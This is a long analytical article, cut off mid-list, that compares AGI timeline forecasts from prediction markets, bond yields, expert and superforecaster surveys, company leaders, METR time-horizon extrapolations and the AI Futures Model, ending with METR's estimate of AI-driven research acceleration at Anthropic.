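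Bets on nearer events attract far more money. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that wagers on a single OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, and that companies were trying to stop employees from using confidential information to bet. Kalshi's AGI rules bar anyone who holds such information, which makes the market fairer but also excludes the people who would know first.

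### What interest rates imply

The government bond market is far larger than any of these. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that bond prices, too, should reflect beliefs about AI. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information.

Their argument concerns real interest rates, the return on savings after inflation. Suppose investors expect transformative AI, which would either make the economy grow many times faster or kill everyone. If they expect to be far richer in twenty years, an extra pound then is worth little to them, so they save less and borrow more now. If they expect to be dead, saving is pointless. In both cases fewer people want to lend, and real rates rise. A standard formula from growth economics, with a term added for extinction, expresses this as

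$$r = \rho + \theta g + m$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

If money became worthless to savers the moment AGI arrived, through either abundance or extinction, the interest rate in this extreme case would rise by the probability of AGI arriving each year. That probability was 9–10% in the December 2024 Metaculus forecast, which would push long-term real rates above 10%. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was below 2% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, and it stayed below 3% through 2025. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about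 30 years, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates.

They supported the theory with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They preferred interest rates to share prices because the effect on share prices is ambiguous. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

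The strength of this evidence depends on how suddenly AGI would change the economy. If AGI had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the drastic effects in the extreme case, a 10% annual chance of its arrival would add just one percentage point to the interest rate, which budget deficits or central-bank policy could easily hide. Someone can expect an AI to pass the four Metaculus tests in 2030 and still lend for thirty years at 2.5% if they think factories, laws and habits will take decades to adjust.

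Critics also doubt that bond prices would reveal such beliefs. An investor who bets on higher rates profits only when other investors come to agree, and may lose money for years before then. If they agree only when AGI is about to arrive, the investor may have little time to enjoy the profits. Some workers might also save more because they expect to lose their wages to AGI and want to own capital first. Their saving would lower rates and could offset part of the predicted rise.

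In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by looking at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government, inflation-protected and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's simple model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely.

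Their result is hard to reconcile with investors taking each release as a sign that transformative AI was closer. It is weaker evidence of how likely investors thought transformative AI was to begin with, since a release can be impressive and still fall short of what they had expected. All the releases also came before most of the swings in the Metaculus forecast, including the shortening in 2026.

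## Surveys of AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

Surveys can show what a particular group believes, including members who would never visit a forecasting site, because researchers choose whom to ask. Metaculus users and bond traders decide for themselves whether to take part. The most recent large survey on AGI is Wave 8 of LEAP, the expert panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

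Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, the median expert gave 80% for the first question and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

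It is easy to misquote this as "experts give AGI a 25% chance by 2039". The 25% applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the unconditional chance is lower:

$$P(\text{AGI by 2039}) = 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

The same multiplication gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Assuming a constant hazard between those dates, the unconditional 25% date and median fall in the early 2040s and about 2057, respectively. These figures are approximate because different people may have given the median answers to the two steps.

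Metaculus' forecast from about the same time gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 and a 50% chance by November 2030. A 20% chance by the end of 2039 works out at about 1.6% a year, or 9% by the end of 2031, whereas the quoted forecast gave 50% by then.

Some of the gap comes from LEAP's demanding definition of AGI. The main text of the institute's post uses the 90th percentile as the threshold, but a footnote gives a stricter definition, AI that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks.

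In the same wave, the panel also rated AI's impact on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture, and a further 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Experts may think AI can have that much impact without doing every desk job. The statistics also differ, since the 35% is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, and the 20% comes from medians.

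### The disputed 23%

An earlier LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. No measurement can settle which scenario 2030 will most resemble, so the institute asked each panellist to predict what share of the panel would pick each one as the closest match. The experts' average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%.

The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated that claim on his technology blog. Critics, apparently led by the blogger titotal, objected that the panel had answered a different question. The report and *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Comments under the announcement record the correction.

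The two statements can be far apart. Let *p* be the chance that progress really is rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share that would choose it even if it isn't. Then

$$0.23 = pa + (1-p)b$$

If *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, then *p* is only 4%, but if *a* is 60% and *b* is zero, *p* is 38%. Nobody can calculate the probability of rapid progress from the 23% without knowing what panellists assumed about *a* and *b*.

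The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this problem because panellists gave the probability that "more than half of the panel agrees", which either happens or doesn't. But they were still forecasting a vote, so an expert who is sure that AGI will exist in 2035 and that colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

### AI Impacts and the wording of the question

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. It surveyed 1,580 of them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

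Todd reports that the median researcher surveyed expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, 28 years before that date and less than two years after the survey. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. This miss is a reason to doubt that the same researchers can date milestones decades away, though it doesn't show that they are equally wrong about HLMI, which also covers plumbing and surgery.

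The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), repeated the 2016 and 2022 surveys with nearly identical questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, so it moved 13 years earlier in one year.

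The same researchers also forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Todd suggested that respondents might have been thinking of jobs that people would keep for human reasons, such as the priesthood. But the question was about what machines could do, so this explanation works only if many respondents misread it. He also considered that they might not have thought carefully about the questions.

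A third answer supports that possibility. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. Respondents who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, also 2043, gave a median of 30%. HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does, so the first probability should be at least as high as the second.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

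| Form of the question | Median respondent reaches 10% | Median respondent reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, respondents supply years | In 5 years (2028) | In 20 years (2043) |
| Fixed years, respondents supply probabilities | In 10 years (2033) | In 40 years (2063) |

Asking researchers for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, doubles the predicted wait. Part of the reason may be that people asked to name a date for a 10% chance feel pushed towards one within their lifetime, whereas people asked for a probability for 2033 can write zero. The 20-year shift from changing the form of the question is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which many people took as a sign of how much ChatGPT had changed researchers' minds.

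Answers to some of the survey's questions depend less on how they are asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or something similar got much the same answer in 2023, with medians of 5% on three and 10% on the other.

The survey's response rate was about 15%. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may have been less likely to open the survey, and would have answered differently. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the survey's published dates are too early.

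### Where "10% by 2027" comes from

The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 comes from curves that AI Impacts fitted to researchers' answers. AI Impacts did not ask anyone for the probability of HLMI by 2027. The earliest year in the fixed-years version of the question was 2033, and in the other version respondents named their own dates, so the figure is indirect evidence that researchers support a fairly early date.

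Each respondent gave three points, such as "10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years". AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three, which gives a smooth curve of probability against time, and then averaged everyone's curves year by year. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of the points but usually not all three. To choose the best curve, the analysis minimised the squared error between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the fitted ones $\hat{p}_i$:

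$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

This treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the curve. Such a gap hardly matters near 50%, but near 0% or 100% it can turn "unlikely" into "practically impossible". Adamczewski found that where the gamma curve fitted badly, it often matched two points closely but was far off the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of HLMI or a similar milestone within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

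He then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points. This barely changed the combined forecast, so the bad fits mostly cancel out. Averaging the answers has a much larger effect. Suppose nine researchers give HLMI a 1% chance by 2027 and one gives it 90%. The average is 9.9%, although nine of the ten think it is nearly impossible. The real answers are skewed in a similar way. On every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the mean probability was above the median in the early years and below it in the later ones.

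"10% by 2027" describes the average curve fairly well but reflects a typical respondent's view poorly. Among those who answered about fixed years, the median chance of HLMI by 2033 was still only 10%.

Adamczewski's own summary pools the answers about tasks and occupations and uses the median. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than 2047, the date usually quoted from the same survey, though it uses no new data. He had only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. Pooling also hides the contradiction between the two sets of answers without resolving it. His advice to report two points from the distribution, and the range of opinion around them, is easier to accept than any particular replacement for 2047.

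### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments about long-term risks. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2060 as the year by which they put the chance at 50%. These figures imply that, if AGI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is about 1.1% until 2048 and 3.3% after that, compared with more than 9% in the quoted Metaculus forecast.

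The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. At a constant 1.1% a year, the chance of AGI by then would be about 8%. Either they thought AGI was less likely to arrive in the early years than in the later ones, or they doubted that Bostrom would agree that a system meeting the Metaculus conditions was AGI.

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an exceptional record who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. They also used the Metaculus definition, and their new forecast put AGI considerably earlier than their 2022 forecast had.

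### What company leaders predict

The leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. In January 2025 they were predicting AGI within two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising LEAP's comparison at the end of that year, puts their predictions for human-level AI at 2026 to 2029. In a review, Todd translated the leaders' statements into a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and noted that their definition was unclear.

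Loose wording makes many of these statements hard to compare with a survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "ten-person, billion-dollar companies" would appear "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested two or three people and about two and a half years, Altman replied that AI could do it sooner. LEAP's experts, answering in late 2025, gave a 5% chance that three companies with at most five employees would each report a value of $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Altman and the experts could both be right, because LEAP asked about three companies, each worth ten times as much as Altman's example.

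AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three predictions with 2025 deadlines as missed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. This is weak evidence about leaders in general, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions and only five of its eleven had settled by September 2026. The verdict on Altman's prediction also depends heavily on what it means for agents to "join the workforce".

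People who discount company leaders' forecasts usually point out that the leaders need investors, customers and recruits, all of whom are easier to attract if AGI seems close. The leaders also chose to spend their careers on AGI, so they would probably expect it early even without these incentives.

Company leaders see models months before anyone else does, which is the best reason to listen to them. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 they were only slightly too optimistic, and that a better estimate for anything they promised in six months was six to 18 months. If "two to five years" from January 2025 is stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040. That is a big extrapolation, because delays over several years may not resemble delays over several months.

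Seeing unreleased models helps company leaders most when they forecast the next model or two. A leader who has watched an unreleased model finish a month-long project knows something useful about next year. But whether AI will be able to do every job in 2035 depends on obstacles that nobody has reached yet, and outsiders may be able to guess about those just as well.

There is also some evidence that the leaders believe what they are telling investors. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Employees answering a questionnaire have less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive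 raising money, though many of them presumably own shares in the company.

### Why the groups differ by decades

| Group | When asked | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | By October 2022 | Metaculus conditions | 25% by 2048, 50% by 2060 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Metaculus conditions | About 28% by 2030 |
| AI Impacts researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
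| AI Impacts researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Company leaders | January 2025 | "AGI", undefined | Within 2–5 years |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Majority of panel agrees that AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

Some of the spread comes from when each group answered. The XPT's median of 2060 is much later than the Metaculus figures from December 2024, but in early 2022 the Metaculus median was 2057, on the same definition. The two groups' forecasts were close until ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and only the Metaculus group kept forecasting after that. Timing can't explain the gap between LEAP and Metaculus, because both of those forecasts date from the middle of 2026.

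Different definitions can produce gaps this large. When AI Impacts asked the same people about occupations instead of tasks, their forecasts differed by 69 years. LEAP requires a commercial product and a majority vote, which must be part of why its dates are later, but nobody has measured how large a part.

Groups can give very different answers to the same question, as Anthropic's staff and the US public did when asked about the same Nobel-level discovery by the same deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If that figure refers to the superforecasters,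 they disagreed with the experts mostly about whether AI would get that good, and largely agreed about how likely the faster progress would be if it did.

Selection clearly also contributes to the differences between surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of volunteers, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The broader AI Impacts sample had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Views like the volunteers' are common among people who work on AI safety, and people who hold them are more likely to volunteer for a survey about AI progress.

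An older survey suggests a smaller effect. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) tabulates answers from a questionnaire whose list of years began in 2012. Attendees of an AGI conference, who presumably took the idea seriously, gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI in its older, looser sense. A sample of the field's top 100 authors gave 2050. This ten-year difference is meaningful, but much smaller than the gap between LEAP and Metaculus.

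We also can't tell from selection who is right. People may be interested in AGI because they already believed it was near, or they may have come to believe that after studying the subject. A survey of them will give early dates either way.

General expertise in AI seems to make little difference to forecasts within LEAP, where experts and superforecasters gave medians only three years apart. The two groups also mostly agreed in Wave 4, the late 2025 survey that included the question about tiny companies. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Among the 264 panellists who answered both the first and eighth waves, superforecasters raised their expected impact of AI by 0.39 points on the Richter scale and experts by 0.20, which halved the gap between the two groups.

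Working inside a leading company seems to matter more. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies, although all of them work on AI. The Anthropic survey fits this. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Someone who sees gains like that every day has a reason to expect more of them. But software companies have more of the kind of work that AI speeds up, so the staff may be generalising from an unusual job.

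The clearest case of inside information changing outsiders' minds came in November 2026, when METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Until then Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. So insiders and outsiders differ partly because insiders have information they could share. But these outsiders already expected AGI early, and a sceptic might have moved much less after reading the same estimate. A company could test whether its employees expect AGI early because of what they learn there or because people with early forecasts are more likely to join. It could survey new employees in their first week and again a year later. Early dates in the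 first survey would suggest selection, while a shift to earlier dates over the year would suggest that employees had learned something inside the company.

These explanations don't account for the disagreement within each group. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. LEAP's experts were similarly split in 2025 over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81% and the least confident at 30%.

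## Forecasts built on measured AI progress

Survey respondents rarely explain how they arrived at a date. A forecast that extends a measured trend is easier to inspect, because it consists of a starting level, a rate of growth and a target. A reader who doubts any of these can change it and see how far the date moves.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, many of them in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people took to do it. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A three-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at that rate on tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may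 finish them in minutes.

The choice of success rate makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. In May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which can serve as the starting level for an example. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the number of months it needs to grow from $H_0$ to a target $H$ is

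$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

A work-month is about 167 hours, or 54 times the May figure, so reaching it takes 5.8 doublings. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings.

| Target, at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year | June 2029 | October 2031 |

All four dates start from the same measurement but differ by up to three and a half years. Changing the doubling time moves the date by 17 to 28 months, and changing the target moves it by 14 to 25. The starting level matters much less. If the true horizon in May had been twice as long as measured, each date would come four or seven months earlier, depending on the doubling time.

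METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months, but the recent pace is closer to four. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

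That slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is the same tenfold growth per year.

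If the work-week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the same formula gives a work-month by July 2027 and a work-year by about the end of July 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the dates are February 2028 and March 2030. These dates are much earlier than those in the table, but they are for an AI that fails at half the tasks of that length.

None of them is a forecast of AGI without an assumption about what horizon AGI requires, which nobody knows. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, says it is unclear which horizon would correspond even to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

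Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon reaches a work-year in June 2028, compared with June 2029 if every doubling takes four months. It then passes every finite length by September 2029, because the intervals add up to only 40 months. The two trends are hard to tell apart in the data so far, but they give very different forecasts for 2030.

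### Do the horizons apply to real work?

Companies can train AI most easily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Most of METR's original tasks were of this type, but the November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

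In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizons forecasters had inferred from the METR trend were 33 times as long as those on real research tasks at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those at either company.

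A constant ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay every date in the table by 20 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. That delay matters but does not change the overall conclusion. Naam also found that the gap had been widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow too, and forecasters would do better to extrapolate the internal data directly.

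Part of the ratio may result from how the comparison was made. Forecasters estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general index, and METR did not measure them. Real tasks also come with vague instructions and missing background, which would slow down a new human employee too. But AI that replaces workers will have to cope with those conditions, so the internal data are closer to what AGI forecasts are about.

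### How the AI Futures Model works

Time horizons describe what AI can do but not why it improves. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast from the causes of progress in her "biological anchors" report. She estimated the computation needed to train human-level AI by comparing it with the brain and with evolution. Her median forecast was about 2050. The AI Futures Model also starts from computation, but includes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development.

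The model's main quantity is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. A company can double it by training with twice as much computation or by finding a method that gets the same result with half as much. The model projects how effective compute will grow and estimates how much each milestone requires.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until August 2026 the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The update favors the uplift method, on the grounds that an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to estimate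 than its time horizon.

A simplified version of the uplift method shows how it arrives at a date. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus one:

$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift $U_0$ of 2, a doubling time $d$ of five months and an uplift $U_{AC}$ of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

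The current uplift is the least reliable of these inputs. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. The formula gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

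The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring. This agreement is only mild support, because each method only sets how much effective compute the milestone requires. All three then use the same projection of effective compute to get a date, so an error in the projection would affect all three dates.

In the model's second stage, AI takes over the rest of AI research. Writing code is only part of the job. Researchers also need "research taste", the ability to choose experiments that are worth running, and they need computing power to run them. A simpler formula by Greenblatt shows how the inputs limit each other. It makes the rate of software progress $S$ depend on research labour $L$, human or AI, and on the computing power for experiments $C$:

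$$S \propto L^{0.55} \, C^{0.45}$$

If labour grows tenfold and computing power for experiments stays the same, software progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast, because the extra researchers, or their AI equivalents, have to wait for experiments to finish.

The third stage is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research effort needed for the next one. By Greenblatt's formula, with a fixed supply of computing power, research labour must then grow more than 3.5-fold with each doubling of efficiency for the next doubling to come sooner. If it grows by less, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly. The August version of the model also includes the time needed to train a new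 AI before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

### The authors' forecasts since *AI 2027*

The group's dates moved later for about a year after *AI 2027* came out, and then moved sharply earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 as the setting, partly because changing it would have been "annoying".

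| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo: most likely year 2027, median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2030 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | 3–5 years later than in the group's previous model |
| January 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo: median December 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
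| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 |

These forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of one big enough to delay TED-AI past 2027, the last figure falls to 28–52%.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also differed in how sure they were. In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range for the same milestone was June 2027 to October 2070. They used the same model and had read the same evidence, so most of the difference must come from the values they chose for its inputs and how much they trusted the model.

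The AI Futures Project said its December 2025 dates were later because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR published evidence about this speedup.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as "employee-like". The team interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at staff surveys, headcount, AI usage, computing power used for training, and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic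 let the team use its models for the work for free.

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025, Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year brought nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate.

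The confidence interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

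The estimate also depends on models the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The recent internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR's team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors had contributed more in late 2025. The team also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the following year.

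Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell which findings rest on evidence they can't see.

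It is unclear which way the redactions should move a reader. METR saw the redacted evidence and still estimated a value near 2, which suggests that the evidence supports the public case. But METR also warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. The 80% figure deserves the least weight because the public version omits the reasons for it.

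In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From a faster index to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration came from AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same 80% share to the measured 1.9 gives 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. Applying it to the all-developer figure of 1.4 would give only 1.3. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so METR's lowest headline figure would have surprised him very little, but its main figure was far above his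 range.

A speed-up of 1.7 for a company's overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the round figure of 2. (She now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.)

1. Effective compute grows through more training computation and through better software. If training computation keeps its old pace and the total doubles its pace, software has to supply the whole increase. It must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast if training computation normally provides between a third and a half of all progress. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
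2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
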